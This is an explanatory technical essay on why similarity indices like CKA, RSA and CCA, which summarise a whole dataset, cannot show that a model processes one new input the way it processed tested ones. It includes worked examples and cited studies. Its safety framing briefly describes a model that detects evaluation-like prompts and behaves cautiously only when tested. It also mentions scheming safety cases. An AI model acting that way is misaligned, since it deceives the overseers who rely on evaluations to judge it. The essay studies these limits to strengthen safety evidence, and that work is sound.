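# Why dataset-level similarity indices such as CKA cannot certify that a single input is processed like tested inputs

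## What CKA, RSA and CCA measure, and what a claim about one input needs

A representational similarity index takes the internal activity that a whole set of inputs produces in two systems and reduces it to a single score for how similarly the systems arrange those inputs. The systems may be two neural networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a brain region. Three indices are widely used: canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s; representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience; and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard choice for comparing neural networks since 2019. In all three, a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

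People can use a score like this in an argument about safety. Suppose a developer has tried a language model on several thousand prompts and found its behaviour acceptable. Users will send the model inputs outside this tested set, and the developer would like to claim that the model will process them as it processed the tested prompts. Someone then offers a high similarity index, such as a CKA of 0.97, as evidence. To judge that evidence, we need to know how much we can infer from the score about any one new input.

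There are good reasons to want evidence from inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that good test scores predict good behaviour in use only if the model reached them through the mechanism its developers wanted, and the scores cannot reveal the mechanism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records a related objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model could not scheme against its overseers. Outside reviewers objected that the evaluations observed behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting behaviour in untested settings as one aim of work on model internals. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features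 inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability might serve as a "test set for safety", provided the internal analysis itself holds for unfamiliar inputs. The study's evidence that this condition holds was encouraging but thin. Features extracted from text alone also responded to images, but the researchers cautioned against inferring much from this.

No safety document from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a CKA, RSA or CCA score to support a claim about untested inputs. The closest ones use a different kind of internal evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on how internal representations change during training and on inhibiting such representations. A 2026 Anthropic system card covers inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness, the model's internal signs that it is being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude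 Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken evaluation awareness in a later model's activations, then checks whether suppressing it changes behaviour. This is an intervention on one model and doesn't need a similarity index.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses CKA to measure how far fine-tuning moved a language model's internal activity, layer by layer, over a set of prompts. In layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model, safety-specific drift was 1.45 to 2.27 times the drift due to instruction format. This finding identifies layers but no individual prompts. *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) comes closer to the argument at issue. It computes CKA between a vision model's features on a source domain and its features on a target domain to study how the model generalizes.

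### Layers, activations and the activation matrix

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and outputs a new list, with one number for each of its units (or neurons). These numbers are the layer's activations for the network's current input. Stacking the lists for $n$ inputs gives an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Here, a system is whatever produces one such matrix, whether a layer, a training checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or a whole model.

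*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), states that the indices all require the two activation matrices to come from the same inputs in the same order, though the matrices may have different numbers of columns. If row 7 of one matrix holds the response to a picture of a dog, row 7 of the other must hold the response to the same picture. Rows that correspond in this way are called paired inputs.

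### CKA

CKA is computed from similarities between inputs. The activation matrices of the two systems, $X$ and $Y$, each have $n$ rows.

The calculation first centers each column by subtracting its average, so that each unit averages zero over the set. It then builds a kernel matrix for each system, which is a table of the similarity between each pair of inputs. In linear CKA the similarity is the dot product of two rows, so the kernel matrices are $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive if inputs $i$ and $j$ push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative if they push it in opposite directions. Both matrices are $n \times n$, however many units the systems have.

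A quantity with the name Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then compares the tables:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

The matrix $H$ does the centering again, for cases where the kernel matrices come from uncentered data. With centered data the trace is simply the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs: multiply the two tables entry by entry and add everything up. The sum grows if someone doubles all the activations, so a final step normalizes it: divide the HSIC of the two tables by the geometric mean of each table's HSIC with itself. With centered data this comes to

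$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The right-hand form holds for linear CKA, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered kernel matrices, with each matrix treated as a single long vector.

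Centering subtracts the set's average activations from each input's activations, so an input's entries depend on which other inputs are in the set. The sum then combines that input's row with all the others.

None of this was a defect for the index's original uses. Statisticians proposed HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent, and its normalized form, CKA, came from work on kernel methods in 2002 and 2012. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues applied CKA to neural networks to answer questions such as whether the same architecture learns similar representations from different random starting points. To check the index, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting points, then matched each layer to the layer in another network with the highest similarity score. Linear CKA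 picked the correct counterpart 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for the average CCA correlation and 15.1 percent for the best CCA variant they tried. These results are strong grounds for using CKA to compare layers, but the check did not test whether two networks represented any particular image similarly.

### RSA

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) set out the method of the same name for neuroscientists, as a way to relate brain measurements, behaviour and computational models to one another. A model has units, while a brain recording has cells or voxels (the small volumes that make up a brain scan), and researchers have no easy way to match units to voxels. The method avoids this problem by measuring the distances between a system's responses to different stimuli. The rows and columns of the resulting table are the stimuli, so tables from different systems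 can be compared directly.

The method has two steps. For each system, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, which gives $D_{ij}=d(x_i,x_j)$ for one system and $E_{ij}=d(y_i,y_j)$ for the other. Then compare the two tables, commonly by correlating their entries over the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{D_{ij}\}_{i<j},\,\{E_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

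Researchers vary both the distance and the measure of agreement used in RSA, so a report of an RSA score needs to describe each. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield et al., 2014) lists the comparisons RSA allows: between stages of processing in one brain or model, between brain and behaviour, between individuals and between species.

### CCA

CCA goes back to Harold Hotelling's work of 1936 and works on the columns of the activation matrices. It looks for a weighted combination of the first system's units and a weighted combination of the second system's units whose values over the $n$ inputs correlate as strongly as possible:

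$$\rho_1=\max_{w,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Ys).$$

CCA then finds a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower system has dimensions. Researchers usually average the coefficients $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ to summarize the result, though some average their squares.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017, *SVCCA*) discarded the directions in which activations hardly vary, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and ran CCA on the rest. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*) introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the plain average of the CCA correlations with one that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's output. Both groups used their methods to follow learning and compare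 trained networks. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input settle into their final form before later ones.

Raghu and colleagues define a neuron's representation as its list of responses over an entire dataset, and they distinguish this from a layer's response to a single input. Morcos and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, because researchers use "activation vector" for both.

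### Four inputs by hand

In a small example, systems A and B have one unit each and receive the same four inputs. We compare them with system C below.

| Input | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B differs from A in that inputs 2 and 3 have changed places. Every column averages zero, so the data are already centered. The kernel matrices of A and B are

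$$K=\begin{pmatrix}9&3&-3&-9\\3&1&-1&-3\\-3&-1&1&3\\-9&-3&3&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad
L=\begin{pmatrix}9&-3&3&-9\\-3&1&-1&3\\3&-1&1&-3\\-9&3&-3&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 256. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 400, so the denominator is $\sqrt{400\times400}=400$ (the factor $1/(n-1)^2$ cancels), and linear CKA is $256/400=0.64$.

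Each system has only one unit, so CCA has no units to combine, and its coefficient is the absolute value of the correlation between the two columns, $(9-1-1+9)/20=0.8$. Its square is 0.64, which equals CKA, as it always does with one unit per system.

For RSA, we use the absolute difference as the distance. For the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, the distances are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4, 2 in system A and 4, 2, 6, 2, 2, 4 in system B. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.4.

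The same pair of systems scores 0.64, 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the index, so saying that two systems are "80 percent similar" means little without giving the formula.

In C, inputs 1 and 2 have swapped the activations they had in A, and input 3 is unchanged. Comparing A with C gives the same scores as comparing A with B: a CKA of 0.64, a CCA of 0.8 and an RSA of 0.4. Input 1 has the same activation in A and B but a different one in C, so these scores cannot be used to tell which inputs' activations changed.

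### Three claims that a high score might seem to support

The scores in the example measure how far two systems agree over a whole set of inputs. They can also carry some information about data outside the set. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image classifiers, each group wider than the last, and measured the CCA distance between networks on the training data. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between that distance and accuracy on test images was −0.96, so networks whose representations agreed more closely also tended to do better on images they had not seen. But test accuracy is also an average over a set, and network width varied along with both CCA distance and accuracy. The result supports a forecast of how many new images a network will classify correctly, but not of which ones.

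Dataset-level similarity indices do not measure whether two systems agree on one given input, even when the dataset is reduced to that input. With a single input, centering subtracts the row from itself, so CKA becomes zero divided by zero. With two inputs, CKA is exactly 1 whenever each system responds differently to the two inputs, regardless of what the systems compute. RSA has a similar limit. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* that a single experimental condition has no representational geometry to evaluate.

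One can, however, stop before the final sum and look at one input's part of the table. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* describes an early case. For each stimulus, the researchers correlated its 91 distances to the other stimuli in human visual cortex with the same 91 distances in monkey visual cortex to get $r_i$, and defined the stimulus's inconsistency as $(1-r_i)^2$. The row score, a more recent measure, applies the same idea to kernel matrices. For systems A and B above, $r_i$ is 0.5 for inputs 1 and 4 and −0.5 for inputs 2 and 3, so the low values identify the inputs that changed places. But each input's $r_i$ also depends on the other inputs. For systems A and C, it is about 0.87 for inputs 1 and 2, which moved, and −0.5 for input 3, which did not. Input 3 has the lower value because its neighbours moved, which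 changed its distances to them.

The developer wanted to claim that the system processes the new input by the same computation it used on the tested inputs. This means that the internal steps responsible for acceptable behaviour on the tested set also produce the output for the new input. A certificate for the new input needs this, because otherwise good behaviour on the tested set gives no reason to expect good behaviour on the new input. Supporting the claim requires comparing how one system processes different inputs, whereas CKA, RSA and CCA compare two systems on the same inputs.

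A perfect CKA score between two systems does not show that either one processes all its inputs the same way. CKA between a model and an exact copy is 1 on any set of inputs where the model's activations vary. This is true even if the model applies one rule to half the inputs and looks up memorized answers for the rest, because the copy does the same. Checking agreement input by input would not reveal the difference either, since the copy matches the model on every input.

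*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes networks that can classify all their training examples correctly either by checking that opening and closing parentheses are equal in number or by checking that they nest properly. The two rules disagree on a closing parenthesis followed by an opening one, because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong. Perfect accuracy on the training distribution therefore does not show whether a network will accept that string. Two networks that both count could score very high on a similarity index such as CKA and both get the string wrong. In the paper's experiments, attention patterns (a record of which parts of the string the network draws on) for familiar strings did predict the rule a network followed on unfamiliar ones, so internal evidence can bear on untested behaviour. However, the prediction was tested across a population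 of networks on synthetic tasks, and the patterns predicted the rule even where the network did not rely on them to carry it out, so they do not show what computation a given string receives.

The same problem matters more for safety in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model may pass an evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluation-like contexts and adjusts its behaviour to them. Every tested prompt could then trigger a cautious procedure, while a new input from an ordinary user could trigger a different one. Two checkpoints of such a model might have a similarity score close to 1 on the tested set, and the second procedure would not affect that score because no tested prompt triggers it.

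Better coverage of inputs only partly narrows this gap. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when networks must resemble one another, states that a CKA score from finitely many inputs "certifies only the sampled representations" unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest. Over a whole task domain, and with continuous representations, its results can extend an equality between two systems to every point. This would show that both systems treat a new input alike, but not whether either treats it as it treated the tested inputs.

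## Comparing a tested set with a new set: the indices need paired inputs

The developer has one model and two sets of prompts, the tested set and a sample of prompts like those users will send. Computing CKA between the model's activations on the two sets would give a meaningless result, because CKA needs paired inputs, and a tested prompt and an unrelated new prompt are not a pair.

CKA, RSA and CCA cannot be calculated if the tested and new sets differ in size. With 1,000 tested prompts and 800 new ones, the kernel matrices have 1,000 and 800 rows, so CKA cannot multiply them entry by entry. RSA would have to compare two lists of distances of unequal length, and CCA would have to correlate columns of unequal length.

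Sets of equal size are more misleading because the software returns a number, even though that number depends on the arbitrary order of the inputs in the file. Suppose a layer with a single unit has activations −3, −1, 1 and 3 on four tested inputs, and four new inputs produce the same four values.

| Activations on the new inputs, in file order | CKA with the tested inputs |
|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1 |
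| −3, 1, −1, 3 | 0.64 |
| −1, 3, −3, 1 | 0 |

The model and the inputs are the same in all three rows. With a thousand inputs in random order, the CKA of a one-unit layer would nearly always be close to 0, however similar the two sets were. To interpret a CKA between two domains, such as the one in *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, a reader therefore needs to know how the researchers paired images across the domains.

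Brown, Shapiro and colleagues observe in *Wild Comparisons* that past studies of the indices mostly varied the networks and kept the inputs fixed. Anyone who adds new inputs has to supply the pairing that the indices require. They can compare two systems on each set separately, match each new input with a tested one, or put both sets into one matrix.

### Two systems, scored on each set separately

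Here the developer adds a second system, such as the checkpoint from before the last round of fine-tuning. They compute the CKA between the two checkpoints on the tested prompts, then again on the new prompts. The rows correspond in both calculations because both checkpoints receive the same prompts. If both scores are high, the two checkpoints arrange the prompts within each set similarly.

If we calculate CKA separately on the tested set and the new set, neither calculation includes the similarity between a tested input and a new one. Suppose both checkpoints respond to four tested inputs with −3, −1, 1 and 3. On four new inputs, the older checkpoint gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the newer one gives 3, 1, −1 and −3. CKA is 1 on each set, although the newer checkpoint has reversed the signs of the responses to the new inputs but not to the tested ones.

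To get the second score, the developer must have the new inputs and run them. A high score on the tested set would be more useful if it predicted a high score elsewhere. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how well scores on one dataset predict scores on another. They used 64 vision models, with about 12 million to over 1.4 billion parameters, and 23 image datasets. The datasets included everyday objects, narrow collections of flowers or aircraft, satellite pictures and medical scans.

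For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every two models on at most 10,000 images. The 64 models gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset also tend to be relatively similar on the other. The mean correlation over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

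A correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for about 57 percent of the variance in the scores on the other. The ordering of model pairs therefore carries over to a considerable extent, but with many exceptions. A high Pearson correlation does not show that the values themselves stay the same. If every pair of models scored exactly 0.3 lower on the second dataset, the correlation would still be 1. In the paper's results, a group consisting mainly of supervised models had high similarity on a dataset of pets but low similarity on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of images in 1,000 object categories. The paper concludes that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", which describes the values better than the ordering.

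How well the ordering carried over depended most on the training objective, the task on which a model learned:

| Training objective | Models | Result across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (learning from images without labels) | 20 | Most consistent ordering, even when compared with models trained on other objectives |
| Image-text (matching pictures with captions) | 14 | Highest similarity to one another, but a less consistent ordering than the self-supervised models |
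| Supervised (predicting class labels) | 30 | Least consistent ordering, especially when compared with image-text models |

Architecture mattered little, and model size mattered somewhat more. The effects of training objective and training data are hard to separate in this sample, since only image-text models had learned from the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with six reference models that covered the three objectives in two architectures, and found the same pattern. They suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which makes the features less stable on images outside those categories. Another explanation they offer is that the layer they used for self-supervised models may lie further from the model's final task.

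In the study, CKA varied little between datasets for pairs of models whose average CKA was very high or very low, and varied most for pairs in the middle. The pattern remained after the researchers stretched the scale near 1, so the ceiling on CKA does not seem to explain it. A score of 0.97 on one tested set does not show the developer that a pair belongs to the stable group, because the average covers all 23 datasets and is very high only if the pair scores high on nearly all of them. Two checkpoints of one language model are also much more closely related than most of these 64 models are to each other, so the study's figures may not apply to them at all.

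The orderings also depended on the dataset. Sets of varied everyday images gave similar orderings, whereas the aircraft images and two sets of medical images agreed with almost no other dataset. A developer whose users send prompts unlike the tested ones is closer to the second case. According to Klabunde and colleagues, two models' outputs may agree on a dataset because its inputs are easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal the models' differences.

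Even within one kind of data, the choice of inputs can outweigh the effect a researcher wants to measure. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) studied vowels because the distances between them can be measured acoustically, independently of any model. They used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with these acoustic distances in 15 languages. The effect of interest was the advantage of pre-trained speech and audio models over simple spectral features, which was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed this advantage by 0.146 on average. Raising the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

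Such choices changed the ranking of the languages but not that of the speech models. This agrees with the results on images, where comparisons between systems also carry over better than comparisons between sets of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski also found that one could recognise a damaging selection of categories only by recomputing the result on others. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), which studies a distance related to CKA on images and recordings from macaque neurons, reports that the distance's scale changed when the comparison included only certain classes of image. So a fall from 0.97 on the tested set to 0.90 on the new one may reflect a different mix of inputs as much as any change in how the two systems process them.

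The two systems can also be two layers of the same network. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that estimate cosmological parameters from simulated maps of the universe. It computes CKA between every pair of layers, on maps from the simulation used in training and on maps from a different one.

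A network trained on gas-temperature maps failed on the unfamiliar simulation, where its $R^2$ for one parameter, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.16. Its layers were much more similar to one another on the unfamiliar maps than on familiar ones, which suggests that the later layers were changing the activations very little. A network trained on maps of total matter kept its accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on both simulations, and its CKA scores were similar on both. Two kinds of map are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that a high similarity score on new inputs does not by itself mean the network is accurate on them.

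### New inputs matched with tested ones

A developer can instead choose new inputs that each correspond to a tested one, for example by rewording or translating every tested prompt. Each new version takes the same row as its original. The comparison then needs only one model, with its activations on the originals in $X$ and its activations on the new versions in $Y$. This comes closest to the developer's question because it compares the same model's responses to tested and new inputs.

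A high CKA here means that the rewordings are arranged relative to one another much as the originals are, so if two originals produce similar activations, their rewordings tend to as well. The score does not measure how close each rewording is to its own original. Suppose a unit's activations are −3, −1, 1 and 3 on four originals and 97, 99, 101 and 103 on their rewordings. Centering subtracts 0 from the first list and 100 from the second, which makes them identical, so CKA is exactly 1. If a later layer switches to a different procedure whenever this unit exceeds 50, it will switch for every rewording and for none of the originals.

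Such a shift could come from something all the rewordings share, for example the loss of a phrase by which the model recognises a test. Rotating all the rewordings' activations would also leave the score at 1. Both matrices come from the same layer, so their columns correspond, and the developer can detect the shift without an index by subtracting each original's row from its partner's row. The difference is 100 every time.

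Matching also limits which new inputs the developer can examine. A reworded prompt can be paired with the tested prompt it was made from, but a request unlike anything in the tested set has no natural match. Evidence is most lacking for these requests, and if the developer pairs them with arbitrary tested prompts, the score again depends on the order of the prompts in the file.

Matching categories instead of single inputs partly avoids the need for paired inputs. As Khaous and Wisniewski explain, a row can represent more than one input, and in studies of object classes or word types it often pools every input with the same label. A developer could make two otherwise unrelated sets comparable by averaging the activations for all tested medical questions into one row and those for all new medical questions into the matching row, then doing the same for legal questions and other categories.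 But averaging merges each prompt with the rest of its category before the index is computed, so a new medical question that the model handles in an unusual way changes its row only slightly.

### Both sets in one matrix

The remaining option is to pool the tested and new inputs, run both systems on all of them, and compute one CKA. Each row then represents the same input in both systems, and the kernel matrices include entries that relate tested inputs to new ones. However, the pooled score can still be very high when the two systems' representations have almost nothing in common.

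Take 1,000 tested and 1,000 new inputs. Both systems place every tested input at +1 and every new input at −1 on one axis. In 50 further dimensions each input has a position at unit length from the origin, in a random direction, and the directions in one system are independent of those in the other. Write $a_i$ for the +1 or −1, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the positions in the two systems. The kernel matrices are then

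$$K_{ij}=a_ia_j+u_i\cdot u_j,\qquad L_{ij}=a_ia_j+v_i\cdot v_j.$$

Within the tested set, $a_i$ is the same for every input, so centering removes it. The remaining $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ averages zero for two different inputs, because the systems are independent. Every input has similarity 1 with itself, so the product is 1 when $i=j$, and the 1,000 inputs contribute about 1,000 to the numerator of CKA. For the denominator, the squared dot product of two random unit-length vectors in 50 dimensions averages 1/50, so the squared entries of each matrix sum to about $1{,}000+1{,}000\times999/50=20{,}980$. The new set gives the same figures.

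In the pooled list, half the $a_i$ are +1 and half are −1, so centering doesn't change them. The product $a_ia_j$ appears in both matrices and its square is always 1, so each of the 4,000,000 pairs of rows adds 1 to the sum. The random positions add little to the sum.

| | Within either set | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ | about 1,000 | about 4,006,000 |
| Sum of $K_{ij}^2$ (and of $L_{ij}^2$) | about 20,980 | about 4,085,960 |
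| CKA | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The 0.05 is chance agreement from the finite sample. The pooled CKA of 0.98 comes from the gap between the sets. It falls to about 0.02 if we delete the shared axis, and it is still about 0.76 if we halve the gap by placing the sets at +0.5 and −0.5. The systems agree only on which set an input belongs to. A reader who saw only the pooled score might take it as evidence that both systems process the new inputs the same way, even though their arrangements of those inputs are unrelated.

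RSA fails in the same way. With squared distances and Pearson correlation, it is close to 0 within each set and about 0.98 for the pool. The average squared CCA coefficient stays at about 0.04 because CCA gives the shared axis no more weight than the other 50 dimensions. But the largest CCA coefficient is 1, so reporting only that coefficient gives the same false impression.

Pooling can also lower the score. In the earlier example, where the newer checkpoint reversed the new inputs, CKA was 1 on each set but is 0 on the pooled eight inputs. So the pooled score, unlike the separate scores, reflects how the two sets lie relative to each other. But a high pooled score may come from that relation alone.

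Real systems could easily share such a gap. If the tested prompts are in English and the new ones in Korean, the inputs fall into two groups, and almost any network will keep those groups apart in its early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identified this problem for RSA and CKA in general in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They called the similarity between inputs a confounder, a common cause that makes two things agree even if nothing else links them. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels tend to get nearly the same activations in a network's first layers, whatever the network has learned.

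Their illustration used the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 20 test images. Two networks whose parameters the researchers had scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A pre-trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images, which should have much more in common, had a CKA of 0.95. To correct for the inputs, Cui and colleagues built a kernel matrix $K_0$ from the raw images and subtracted as much of it as would fit each system's own matrix:

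$$dK=K-\hat{\alpha}K_0,$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the multiple of $K_0$ that makes the remainder smallest. CKA on the remainders was 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which reverses the order. Twenty images are very few, and CKA tends to run high when a layer has more units than there are inputs, so some of the 0.99 may come from the sample size.

A larger experiment tested whether the indices could tell trained networks from random ones. It compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On average across the networks' blocks of layers, 24 percent of the trained pairs scored above the range of the random pairs on CKA, and 2 percent did on RSA. The correction raised these figures to 50 and 25 percent. In the last four blocks, no trained pair scored above the random range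 on any version of either index, perhaps because networks trained on different classes of image have little in common there.

This correction would reveal that the score in the pooling example is misleading if the gap between the sets were visible in the raw inputs. Subtracting each set's own average from its rows before pooling is simpler, and it removes the gap whatever its source, leaving a CKA of about 0.02. Both corrected scores still sum over all pairs of inputs, so neither can show that a single input is processed like the tested ones.

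### Comparisons that need no pairing

Statisticians have long compared unrelated samples without matching their members, and these methods work directly on one system's activations for a tested set and a new set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common choice. It takes a kernel $k$, a function that measures how alike two rows are, and compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity across the two. For $m$ tested rows $x_i$ and $n$ new rows $z_j$,

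$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(z_j,z_{j'})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j).$$

If $k$ is the dot product, this is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets, which is about 4 for either system in the pooling example. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two rows move apart, MMD can detect any difference between the distributions the two sets come from, given enough data. The order of the rows does not affect MMD. It would detect the shift of 100 in the rewordings, which CKA missed.

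However, every term in the formula is an average. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing one of 1,000 new inputs with any other input changes the MMD by at most $\sqrt{2}/1{,}000$, or about 0.0014. The MMD can therefore be small even when a few new inputs have activations unlike any in the tested set.

Another method compares the units' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of units varies together over a set. The inputs in the two sets don't need to be paired, because the units belong to the same layer, so the matrices have the same size and their entries correspond. But a covariance matrix contains very little information about individual inputs. For example, activations of −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, and so do activations of $-\sqrt5$, $-\sqrt5$, $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt5$, although the two lists have no values in common.

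Klabunde and colleagues survey other quantities that don't require matched rows. The geometry score estimates the number of holes in the shape the activations form. Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the activations, and magnitude is the length of the average row. The survey covers these quantities as ways to compare models, but they can also be calculated for two sets of inputs in one model. They also summarize each set as a whole, so a new input could lie in a quite different position without changing the number of holes or the dimension.

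MMD can be computed for a single new input. With $n=1$ and a Gaussian kernel, the only part of the formula that depends on the new input is its average similarity to the tested inputs. The developer then learns whether the input's activations in one layer lie in a region that the tested inputs also occupy. But an input close to the tested ones in that layer can still cross a threshold in a later layer that none of them crossed.

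## What the indices treat as identical although the computation differs

A developer can match each new prompt with a tested one and still get a CKA of 1 when every new prompt's activations have shifted by 100, as in the example of the rewordings. Researchers call the changes that leave an index's value the same its invariances. A model's computation on an input can change in any of these ways without affecting the score.

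### The invariances and the reasons for them

The table shows how altering the activations of only one of the two systems affects each index. The RSA results hold for Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation.

| Change to one system's activations | CKA | RSA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add a constant to a unit's activation on every input | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate or reflect the activations, or reorder the units | Same | Same | Same |
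| Multiply all activations by one number | Same | Same | Same |
| Apply any other invertible linear map, such as stretching one unit tenfold | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same |

The second row holds for linear CKA because a rotation multiplies the activation matrix $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^{\top}=I$, so the kernel matrix stays the same, $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top}=XQQ^{\top}X^{\top}=XX^{\top}$. CCA has the widest invariance because it searches over all weighted combinations of units, and any invertible mixing of the units leaves the same combinations available.

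These invariances make sense for comparing two separately trained networks. Their units have no common order, so the counterpart of unit 12 in one network may be unit 340 in the other, or a combination of several units. Comparing unit 12 in each network would show a difference unrelated to what the networks do.

The next layer's weights can also compensate for a linear change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe this for a network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ and the result by another, $W_2$. Replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, and the output is

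$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1x=W_2W_1x.$$

$Q$ changes the hidden activations, but the output is the same for every input. CCA ignores all such changes, and CKA ignores those in which $Q$ is a rotation or a uniform rescaling. In both cases the reasoning depends on each network having its own $W_2$, adjusted to its own hidden activations.

### A rotation inside one network

When a developer compares tested prompts with their variants in one network, the same later weights multiply the activations of both. Those weights do not change with the input, so they do not gain a $Q^{-1}$ that would undo a transformation $Q$ of the activations.

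Suppose a layer has two units, drawn as two axes. Four tested inputs lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on axis 1, and their matched variants lie at the same values on axis 2. The next layer computes a readout, a weighted sum of the two units, with weight 1 on axis 1 and 0 on axis 2.

| Pair | Tested input | Variant | Readout, tested input | Readout, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | −3 | 0 |
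| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The two kernel matrices are identical. For example, the entry for pairs 1 and 4 is −9 in both. CKA, RSA and CCA are therefore all exactly 1. If the model refuses a request whenever the readout is positive, it refuses tested inputs 3 and 4 but none of the variants.

CKA is 1 because a quarter turn would map the tested inputs' rows exactly onto their variants' rows, but the model doesn't perform that turn. Comparing the two sets' averages wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both are zero. The distance between each variant's row and its partner's row does reveal it, at about 4.2 for pairs 1 and 4 and about 1.4 for pairs 2 and 3. The example shows only that a perfect score is compatible with this failure, not that rewording a prompt rotates a real model's activations this way.

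Uniform scaling also leaves CKA unchanged. If the variants stay on axis 1 but shrink to a tenth of the size, from −0.3 to 0.3, CKA is again 1. But a later unit that responds only above 2 will respond to the fourth tested input and to none of the variants.

If a variant and its original had identical activations in a layer that supplies everything the later layers use, those later layers would compute the same output for both. A CKA of 1 shows only that the activations match after the best shift, rotation and rescaling. The later layers receive the activations without these adjustments, so the outputs can still differ.

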